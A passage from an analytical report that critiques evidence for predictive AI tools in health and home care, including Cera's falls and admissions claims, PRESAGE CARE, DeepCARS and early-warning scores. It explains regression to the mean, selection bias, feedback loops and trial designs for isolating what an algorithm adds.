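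The clearest example comes from Camden, New Jersey, one of the poorest cities in the United States. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers became nationally known for "hotspotting", using hospital data to find the people admitted most often and giving them intensive support. The programme did not use AI. Staff looked for people who had already been in hospital at least once in the previous six months, had at least two chronic conditions, and had other difficulties such as homelessness, addiction or taking many medicines. Fewer than 0.5% of the city's residents qualified, but they accounted for 11% of its hospital spending.

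Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Health Care Hotspotting*, randomised 800 of these patients to the programme or usual care. Nurses, social workers and health coaches visited programme patients at home an average of 7.6 times, phoned them about nine times, and went with them to doctors' appointments. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3% of programme patients had been readmitted, compared with 61.7% of the control group. Average payments to hospitals were also similar, at $18,130 for the programme group and $17,650 for the control group.

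The share of the programme's patients with a hospital admission was 38 percentage points lower in the six months after they joined than in the six months before. The share fell just as much in the control group, which got no help from the programme. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked like a great success. The entry rule accounts for almost all of the fall, because everyone in both groups had to have been admitted in the previous six months. The share therefore started at 100% and could only stay there or fall.

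The apparent effect also depends on which earlier period researchers choose. Compared with the period from 12 to 18 months before patients joined, the share with an admission rose by 29 percentage points. The same programme can therefore appear to bring a large benefit or serious harm to the same patients. The result differs again when researchers count admissions instead of people, because the average number in six months fell by similar proportions in both groups, from 1.72 to 1.52 (about 12%) in the programme and from 1.78 to 1.54 (about 13%) in the control group.

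The trial does not show that all such programmes fail. Its confidence interval includes a reduction in readmissions of up to six percentage points, and other organisations in Camden were improving usual care at the same time. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that greater participation was associated with fewer readmissions. The Coalition was one of the institutions behind that analysis. The finding may be right, but overall readmission rates were the same in both groups, so if the programme helped the patients who took part more, the others must have done somewhat worse than similar people in the control group.

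Predictive AI can have the same problem even when it doesn't use past admissions. Suppose a person's chance of falling is 2% in a good week and 6% in a bad one, and half of all weeks are bad. Software that reads vital signs and carers' notes correctly flags people in their bad weeks. In later weeks their risk averages 4%, so falls drop by a third even if nobody responds to the alert. A more accurate model would make the apparent benefit larger because it is better at flagging people when their risk is highest. This is probably also why emergency department visits fell among the people in Torbay who declined coaching.

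The Spanish study largely avoids this problem, because it compared different patients in each period instead of following the same ones.

### Cera's falls pilot

Cera, the home-care company whose falls tool NHS England credits with saving over £1 million a day, did follow the same people. *Impact of Predictive Modelling and Application of Preventative Measures* (Heger, Windle and colleagues, 2024) reports a six-week pilot with 614 clients at ten branches. Software sorted clients by fall risk and sent daily alerts to staff, who reviewed care plans and added tasks to prevent falls. Falls were 20% lower than before the pilot, but the study had no control group and all five researchers worked for Cera.

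How much regression to the mean contributed depends on how Cera chose the 614 people. If they were all the clients of those branches, the effect would be small. If staff selected them because they had recently fallen or had a high score, regression to the mean could account for the entire 20%. The season or weather could also have changed over such a short period. Clients who went into hospital during the pilot could no longer fall at home, which would lower the count unless the researchers corrected for it. However, carers who are told to watch for falls may record more of them, which would make the reduction look smaller than it was.

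The reported P value of 0.00003 is also hard to explain. Heger and colleagues do not give the number of falls. If they compared two periods of equal length, a 20% reduction would need about 780 falls before and 630 after to produce that P value. But they put the weekly chance of a fall in the moderate and high-risk groups at 6% or less. At 6%, 614 people would have about 220 falls in six weeks, and a 20% reduction would give a P value of about 0.03 at best. A few people may have fallen very often, or the test may have treated related observations as independent.

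Ubergizmo's *AI pilot reduces elderly falls, aims to cut hospital admissions* (2023) gives the counts for an earlier pilot, in which 134 clients had 29 falls in the fortnight before Cera introduced the tool and 23 afterwards, a reduction of 21%. If both counts cover a fortnight, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large nearly half the time. The rate before the pilot was about 11 falls per 100 people a week, well above the 6% risk in the later study, so these clients may have had an unusually bad fortnight.

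The Independent mentions two more pilots in 2023, with 800 and 2,254 people, and gives Cera's figure of a 20% reduction in falls. Several similar results make chance a less likely explanation, but they do not rule out regression to the mean, which would recur each time Cera chose clients in the same way.

Heger and colleagues estimate that if the tool does prevent one fall in five, using it for all 16,000 of Cera's clients would avoid 602 hospital stays and save £5.5 million a year. That is fewer than two hospital stays a day and about £15,000 a day, which is 1.5% of the £1 million a day in NHS England's announcement.

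### The study of hospital admissions

*New AI-led social care model to save £1bn per year* (Care Management Matters, 2024) traces Cera's figure of a 52% reduction in hospital admissions to a peer-reviewed retrospective cohort study by the data-science company Faculty, published in 2022. According to its title, the study evaluated the association between a "digital care plan" and hospitalisation rates. The higher figure of "up to 70%", which NHS England repeats, is Cera's own later estimate.

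People receiving care at home are particularly difficult to study with a retrospective cohort study, which uses past records and does not randomise anyone. Many start home care soon after a hospital stay, when their risk of readmission is highest, so their admissions would tend to fall over the following months under any care plan. Clients who become very ill may move to a residential home or die, which leaves a healthier group in the later records. A comparison group would account for some of this if its members started home care at the same stage of illness.

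The study also evaluated a care plan, not just the predictions. Digital Health's *Cera AI-led social care forecast to save NHS £1bn a year* describes the care plan as a platform that uses AI. In City AM's later *AI home care saves NHS and government over £1bn*, Faculty's head of health credited "predictive analytics and low-cost interventions" with halving hospitalisations.

Faculty's own figures make that hard to accept. Its *The power of data to keep people well at home* says that the algorithm predicts 80% of hospital admissions up to a week ahead, and that up to half of those are potentially preventable. Preventing all of the preventable ones would reduce total admissions by up to 40%. A 52% reduction would require preventing 65% of the predicted admissions, and a 70% reduction would require preventing 88%. The care plan may prevent other admissions without using predictions, but those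 should not be attributed to the algorithm. Faculty's *Halving hospitalisations and keeping people well at home with AI* describes the same algorithm but omits the estimate of how many admissions are preventable, and says that the company "helped halve hospital admissions".

### The £1 billion estimate

Faculty, which built the algorithm, also produced the estimate that Cera has saved more than £1 billion since 2023. This conflict of interest is similar to AlgoDx's in the Swedish sepsis model.

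An earlier version of the claim, published in 2024, put the saving from Cera's service at £1 million a day. The service was avoiding at least 233 emergency admissions a month, according to a Cera analysis that Faculty validated, and freeing more than 1,210 bed days at an average cost of £460 each. Those bed days are worth about £557,000 a month, or £18,000 a day, so more than 98% of the claimed saving must come from something other than hospital beds.

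Med-Tech News' *Cera's AI-led social care model* lists other possible sources of savings, including fewer emergency department visits, fewer delays in leaving hospital and less use of residential care. Residential care is probably the largest. Spread over 16,000 clients, £1 million a day is about £23,000 per person a year. Heger and colleagues' figures imply that a hospital stay costs roughly £9,100, so each client would have to avoid two and a half stays a year to save that much. Avoiding a place in a residential home could save a comparable sum, but home care was helping people do that long before anyone added predictive software. If Faculty compared Cera's clients with people in residential homes, much of the £1 billion is the value of home care itself. Measuring what the software adds would require comparing Cera's clients with similar people who receive home care without it.

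Other figures suggest that the estimates are only loosely tied to results. In October 2023, Bdaily's *AI-powered homecare to save NHS £100m this winter* reported that Cera planned five million visits over the winter. Digital Health later reported 7.5 million visits but the same estimated saving of £100 million, so the saving per visit was a third lower than the plan implied. The 2024 forecast was for savings to reach £2 million a day by summer 2025, but The Independent's *How AI is saving the NHS more than £1.5m a day* reported a lower figure in September 2025.

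The count of prevented events may also have started as a target. The Independent's report on the falls pilots said Cera hoped to prevent up to 250,000 falls and 500,000 hospital admissions a year as use of its software grew. Together, those targets are about 2,050 events a day, close to the 2,000 that NHS England says the tool already prevents. The match could be a coincidence, but 2,000 a day is far more than the 233 emergency admissions a month, about eight a day, that Cera reported in 2024.

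Independent evaluation of this kind of service is possible. *The impact of digital technology in care homes* used routine records to study Health Call, an app that care-home staff use to send residents' observations to a clinician for triage. The study's first author was at Lancaster University, not at the app's supplier. HDR UK's *Remote health monitoring smartphone app reduces emergency hospital admissions from care homes* reports a 25% reduction in those admissions. That study was not randomised either, so the reduction may be partly due to differences between the homes or residents. But the reduction is half of what Cera claims, for a service in which a clinician reviews the observations.

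## Separating the algorithm from the people and routines around it

Health Call, the care-home app linked to 25% fewer emergency admissions, appears to work without machine learning. According to *The impact of digital technology in care homes*, staff enter a resident's vital signs and a structured description of the problem. The app then calculates NEWS2, a revised version of the simple score NEWS, and a clinician with access to the resident's health record advises the staff. Before the app, staff phoned for advice, sometimes with incomplete information.

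The study estimates that the app lowered NHS costs by £57 per resident a month in 2018 and £113 in 2021. Those figures exclude the price of the app and the time care-home staff spend on it. The estimated savings may also be too high, because the researchers used hospital discharge records to determine when people lived in a care home. For many residents, the period recorded without the app therefore begins just after a hospital stay, when another stay is especially likely.

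If a supplier had added a machine-learning score to the service in this study, the fall in admissions would probably have looked like the algorithm's effect.

### What arrives with the software

Hospitals usually make other changes when they install a predictive tool. They may train staff, hire nurses, write a response protocol and check patients more often. Comparing care with and without the tool and these changes together can't show which of them caused any difference.

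Rutgers Health reported that RWJBarnabas Health spent several years developing its use of the Epic Deterioration Index, including how to deliver the alerts and train clinicians. At Kaiser Permanente, an American health system, off-site nurses screened the alerts from a similar tool. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites that programme as a test of an algorithm together with the infrastructure around it.

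A buyer may need the answer to one of three questions, and each requires a different comparison.

| Question | Comparison needed | Who most needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the whole programme work? | The programme against usual care | A health service with no organised response to warnings |
| Does the algorithm add to it? | The same staff and response, with and without the algorithm | A hospital that has a response team and is considering a software licence |
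| Does the algorithm beat a simple score? | The same staff and response, with either score triggering the alerts | A hospital that already uses NEWS |

The software may account for only a small part of a programme's benefit. Suppose that the invented hospital avoids 25 deteriorations a year with its software and a trained response team, and that the same team guided by NEWS would avoid 20. If each deterioration has a marginal cost of €3,000, the five additional ones avoided with the software save €15,000, while the software costs €100,000. The software is then a poor purchase, although the team may be well worth keeping.

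A health service that buys a complete package, such as telephone coaching, may not care which part works as long as the whole is worth its price. It has more reason to care at contract renewal, if a competitor offers the same coaching with a cheaper way of choosing patients.

### Why ignored alerts are a poor comparison

Some researchers compare alerts that staff acted on with alerts they didn't act on. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of a Machine Learning–Based eHealth System* (Havreng-Théry, Fouchard and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for PRESAGE CARE, a French system for older people living at home. Every week, home care aides answered 25 yes-or-no questions about each client in a phone app. A machine-learning model used the answers to predict emergency visits in the next 7 to 14 days. If the risk was high, a nurse received an alert and decided what to do.

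Over a year, the system raised 66 alerts about 60 people in Brittany. Staff intervened after 21 alerts, and one of these was followed by a hospital stay. Of the 45 alerts without an intervention, 10 (22%) were followed by a stay. The paper's text mistakenly gives this figure as 10 of 11, but its table shows 10 of 45. The reported P value, below 0.001, would fit 10 of 11. With 10 of 45, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small numbers, gives about 0.15.

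More alerts would make the comparison more precise but would not remove its bias, because the alerts staff acted on were not a random sample. Suppose a system raises 100 alerts, and 20 of the patients go into hospital within hours, before a nurse can visit. The nurse visits 40 of the other 80. The visits have no effect, so 10% of the visited patients and 10% of the unvisited patients among those 80 later go into hospital. That makes 4 hospital stays among the 40 visited patients (10%) and 24 among the 60 others (40%), including the 20 early ones, so the visits appear to cut the rate of hospital stays by three-quarters.

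The bias can also make useful visits look harmful if nurses visit the people who worry them most and rightly dismiss false alarms.

Havreng-Théry and colleagues also had a control group of 60 people who received usual home care. Ten people in the PRESAGE CARE group had an emergency hospital stay, compared with 15 controls (P=0.26). Emergency hospital costs were 46% lower in the PRESAGE CARE group (€58,976 compared with €108,641), but a few long stays made the costs so uneven that the P value was 0.20. After the researchers added the costs of training, nurses' time and extra GP consultations, the difference was about €740 per person a year (P=0.25).

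That €740 has to cover the price of the system, which the supplier provided free for the study. The total also seems to leave out planned hospital stays, and five of the six planned stays were in the PRESAGE CARE group. The study was not randomised, so the groups may not have been equally healthy to begin with. Six people in the control group died during the year, compared with one in the other group, and a weekly questionnaire seems unlikely to account for a difference that large. Some of the researchers worked for PRESAGE, the company behind the system.

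### The Korean study of cardiac arrests

*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines its two main groups by whether staff responded to an alert. The alerts came from DeepCARS, software that uses four routine vital signs to estimate a ward patient's risk of cardiac arrest in the next 24 hours. At Inha University Hospital in South Korea, 2,906 admissions in 2023 triggered an alert. Patients whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours of the alert formed the "AI-guided" group, and the rest formed the "usual care" group.

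In the AI-guided group, 15 of 1,409 patients (1.1%) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, compared with 31 of 1,497 (2.1%) in the usual care group. Fewer patients in the AI-guided group also died in hospital (24, compared with 41). But the DeepCARS software was running for both groups, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

It is also weak evidence that responding to alerts helped. The hospital's response team worked from 7am to 6pm on weekdays, and many of the usual care patients had arrived when the team was off duty and fewer staff were available. A patient whose heart stopped an hour after the alert could also be counted in the usual care group because nobody had responded yet. If 15 of that group's 31 cardiac arrests happened this way, excluding them would lower its arrest rate to 1.1%, the same as in the other group.

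The survival curves have a related problem. They start when staff responded for the AI-guided group, but at the alert for the usual care group. Arrests that happened during the wait for a response could therefore be counted only in the usual care group.

Park and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, department, NEWS at admission, season and weekday, but could not obtain data on patients' other illnesses. They calculated that only a strong unrecorded difference between the groups could explain the result. That calculation does not account for arrests that happened before staff could respond.

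The paper also reports that cardiac arrests and deaths were ten times as common when staff responded after 20 to 24 hours as when they responded within four hours. Responding faster may have helped, but some patients may have been treated late because they only became visibly ill late, in which case the delay did not cause their deterioration.

### Algorithms against simple scores

Running several scores on the same patients can at least show which one predicts best. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores over 362,926 stays at seven hospitals in the north-eastern United States. In 16,693 of those stays, the patient moved from a ward to intensive care or died on a ward. The table shows results for three of the scores, at alert thresholds chosen to give them similar sensitivity.

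| Score | AUC | Stays with an alert | Deteriorations caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART (machine learning) | 0.895 | 73,761 (20%) | 13,989 |
| NEWS (simple points score) | 0.829 | 115,301 (32%) | 14,055 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 (33%) | 13,685 |

NEWS, which a nurse can work out without a computer, flagged fewer patients and caught more deteriorations than the Epic index, which hundreds of hospitals use. At a higher threshold, NEWS typically gave eight hours' warning, compared with one hour for the Epic index. Results may differ at other hospitals, since the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS in two of three earlier studies elsewhere.

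But the best score, eCART, was also a machine-learning model. It caught almost as many deteriorations as NEWS and flagged 41,540 fewer stays. For the invented hospital's 10,000 patients, that would mean about 1,140 fewer people to check. At €50 per alert, the time saved is worth about €57,000 a year, which is less than the €100,000 a tool is assumed to cost, and most of it would not be a cash saving. So a better algorithm can improve on NEWS without paying for itself. The researchers include staff of AgileMD, the company that makes eCART, so a comparison by an independent team would be useful.

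RWJBarnabas had good results with the Epic index despite the index's weak performance. If hospitals can lower deaths with a mediocre score, perhaps most of the benefit comes from sending a skilled team to the bedside. NEWS might then do as well at no licence cost, but RWJBarnabas did not test this.

Edelson and colleagues note that their comparison may have been unfair to Epic, because staff could see the Epic scores during the study, while the researchers calculated eCART and NEWS afterwards. If a nurse saw a high Epic score and prevented a deterioration, the study would count that score as a false alarm. The results were similar at hospitals that sent alerts to nurses' phones and those that did not, which suggests the distortion was small.

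### How a working tool spoils its own accuracy record

When treatment is effective, the distortion can be large enough to make a useful model look inaccurate. Suppose staff at the invented hospital act on all 180 true alerts and prevent 80% of those deteriorations, avoiding 144 events, nearly half of the hospital's total. Only 36 of the 1,200 alerts now precede a deterioration, so the measured positive predictive value falls from 15% to 3%. The software flagged only 36 of the 156 deteriorations that still happen, so its measured sensitivity falls from 60% to 23%.

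When staff treat a patient because of a prediction, the treatment can change the predicted outcome. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, call such treatments "confounding medical interventions". Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that the models that prompt the most successful treatments may therefore appear the least accurate, and that clinicians may then stop trusting them.

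Retraining the model on the new records could make matters worse. Those records contain many patients with alarming vital signs who stayed well because staff treated them. A model trained on them may rate such patients as low-risk and stop raising the alerts that led to the treatment.

Conversely, a harmful model can look better than it is. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Doctors follow a rule against giving ECMO, a treatment that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to patients with a chance below 10%. The patient dies without it, which seems to confirm the prediction. After retraining on such cases, the model puts the next patient's chance at zero. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* examines when a model can harm patients in this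 way and remain accurate, and finds that worse accuracy after launch may be a sign of benefit.

Suppliers can't simply treat a fall in accuracy as proof of success, however. A model also becomes less accurate when a hospital changes its laboratory tests or admits different patients. In principle, a hospital can correct for the prevented events:

true positive predictive value = measured value + events avoided / alerts

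In the original version of the invented hospital, where staff prevent 25 events, adding 25 / 1,200 brings the measured 13% back to 15%. But nobody can observe the prevented events. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) estimates their number from how well the treatment works and how much more often staff use it after launch. In the paper's simulations, a 16-percentage-point increase in treatment made the measured positive predictive value about 65% too low, and the method closely recovered the true value.

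The method is harder to apply in real hospitals because it requires data on everything that affects both who gets treatment and how patients do. Ansari and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can test whether those data are complete. A hospital that could reliably estimate how many events its alerts prevent would already know the most important thing it wanted to learn from the accuracy figures.

### Withholding alerts at random

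A more direct solution is to have the software score every patient but randomly choose whose alerts reach staff. The Mayo Clinic's trial of electrocardiogram software worked this way. *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration* describes a similar plan for 200 patients, most recovering from operations, at a London hospital. All wear sensors that track pulse, breathing and oxygen levels, but staff receive alerts for only half. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the alerts and the response to them, not from the sensors.

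Patients whose alerts stay silent also let researchers measure the software's accuracy without distortion, because staff don't treat these patients in response to it. Running the software silently before a trial can reveal technical faults too. In *Development to implementation to evaluation*, researchers checked 25 patients before a trial of another algorithm and found that the record system had replaced missing vital signs with zeros for four of them.

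Such trials need not be expensive. *Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a trial that used the electronic record and routine care for every step from screening and consent to randomisation and outcome collection, with no dedicated research team. It tested an alert about limiting fluids for people with heart failure, but a hospital could randomise predictive alerts in much the same way.

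Nurses who learn from the alerts usually care for both groups, so the trial may understate the effect. Ansari and colleagues point out that withholding alerts may put patients at risk once clinicians rely on them. Randomising is therefore easiest before launch, while nobody knows whether the alerts help.

Researchers also have to compare the randomly assigned groups. *Non-linear association between AKI alert detection rate by physicians and medical costs* uses data from a trial of kidney-injury alerts that randomised 6,030 patients. But it relates costs to how often physicians detected the alerts, which was not randomised, so the analysis loses the protection of randomisation, as did the French comparison of acted-on and ignored alerts.

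### The same team with a different trigger

To find out whether an algorithm beats NEWS, a hospital would randomly assign which score triggers the call and keep the response team, training and number of alerts the same. SHIELD-RT did not make this comparison.

The CONCERN trial came close to isolating what an algorithm adds to existing care, because the main difference between its wards was a coloured icon. The lower death rate it found is therefore better evidence for the software itself than the RWJBarnabas results. But Kim and colleagues note that the trial took place largely where the software was developed, and that models often perform less well elsewhere.

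A trial comparing the algorithm directly with NEWS would have to be very large if the two scores mostly agree. Detecting five fewer deteriorations per 10,000 patients, as in the earlier example, would take about 1.7 million patients in each group. Researchers could reduce that number by randomising only patients whom one score flags and the other does not, because the choice of score makes no difference to the rest.

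### Patients just above and below the threshold

Hospitals that already use a tool for everyone may still be able to test it without withholding alerts. Software that raises an alert at a score of 65 will do so for a patient who scores 66 but not for one who scores 64, although the two are almost equally ill. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, explain that small random errors in measurement make people just above and just below a threshold comparable, even in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes below the threshold and another to those above it. The gap between the two lines at the threshold is the estimated effect of the alert.

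*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this method at Stanford Hospital in California. When a patient's Epic score reached 65, an alert prompted the nurse and doctor to meet and go through a checklist of possible causes. The main analysis covered 963 patients whose highest score was within seven points of the threshold. At the threshold, the alert lowered the share of patients who needed a rapid response call, a move to intensive care or resuscitation by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1).

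The researchers repeated the analysis on patients for whom the software had calculated scores that staff never saw. They found no significant gap at the threshold of 65, as expected if the alert caused the gap in the main analysis. The result is still fragile, because although the estimates favoured the alert for every range of scores they tried, the confidence interval included zero when the range extended more than nine points either side of the threshold.

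The reduction is also hard to translate into savings. A nurse and doctor who have just reviewed a patient together may see less need for a rapid response call, so part of the reduction could be one kind of review replacing another. Deaths hardly changed. Transfers to intensive care, which matter more for costs, fell by 7.5 points, but the interval runs from a fall of 16.7 to a rise of 1.6.

Patients on both sides of the threshold were treated on the same wards by the same staff, with the same general training, so none of these can explain the gap. The checklist meeting can explain it, because it came with the alert. The hospital's plan for the project, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, defines the intervention as the model, the delivery of its predictions and the teamwork that follows. The Stanford researchers therefore describe their result as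 the effect of the whole package, not of the score alone.

The result also applies only to patients who score near 65. Doctors may already know that a patient who scores 85 is deteriorating, and a patient who scores 40 may have little to gain. In the seven hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, a threshold of 65 would have caught only 30% of deteriorations. A hospital could use its existing records to compare bills for patients on either side of its threshold, but with fewer than 1,000 patients it would probably detect only a very large difference in costs.

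### Switching hospitals over in random order

The VITAL-MD trial, which Kim and colleagues describe, tests DeepCARS much more rigorously than the earlier Korean study did. Between April 2025 and March 2026, four South Korean hospitals switched from conventional scores to DeepCARS in random order. Their response teams kept the same procedures. Each hospital set its alert threshold to produce about as many alerts as before, so any improvement in patient outcomes should not be due to a larger number of alerts.

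The software ran silently before each switch, so the researchers can identify high-risk patients the same way in both periods. The main analysis will count cardiac arrests among all of them, whether or not anyone responded to the alert. This removes the main flaw in the earlier study, where the response determined a patient's group.

Kim and colleagues write that the trial isolates the "pure effect" of the DeepCARS software. That claim is too strong, because doctors, ward nurses and response teams receive training both before and after the switch. Any benefit from reminding them about the signs of deterioration will count as a benefit of the software. Giving hospitals similar general training at the start of the trial would have reduced this problem.

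The protocol requires that participating hospitals have never used DeepCARS, but Park and colleagues studied its use at one of the four, Inha University Hospital, throughout 2023. Staff there may have kept some habits they learned then, which would make the later switch appear less useful.

Because the trial has only four hospitals, an unrelated change at one of them, such as losing experienced nurses, could noticeably affect the result. There may also be fewer cardiac arrests than expected. The trial's calculations use an assumed rate of 6.7% among flagged patients under usual care, but the rate in the earlier study was 2.1% among patients who received no response and 1.6% overall. The new thresholds may select sicker patients, but if the rate is again about 2%, the trial would need more than three times as many flagged patients.

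VUNO, the company that makes DeepCARS, employs some of the researchers and hosts the trial's database. Under the protocol, VUNO staff cannot see outcome data until the database is final, and an independent statistician will analyse the results, which the researchers expect in 2027. Costs are not a planned outcome, but the trial records days in hospital and in intensive care. Health economists could later use these to estimate how much hospital spending changed, provided they also count the licence, the training and the time spent on alerts.
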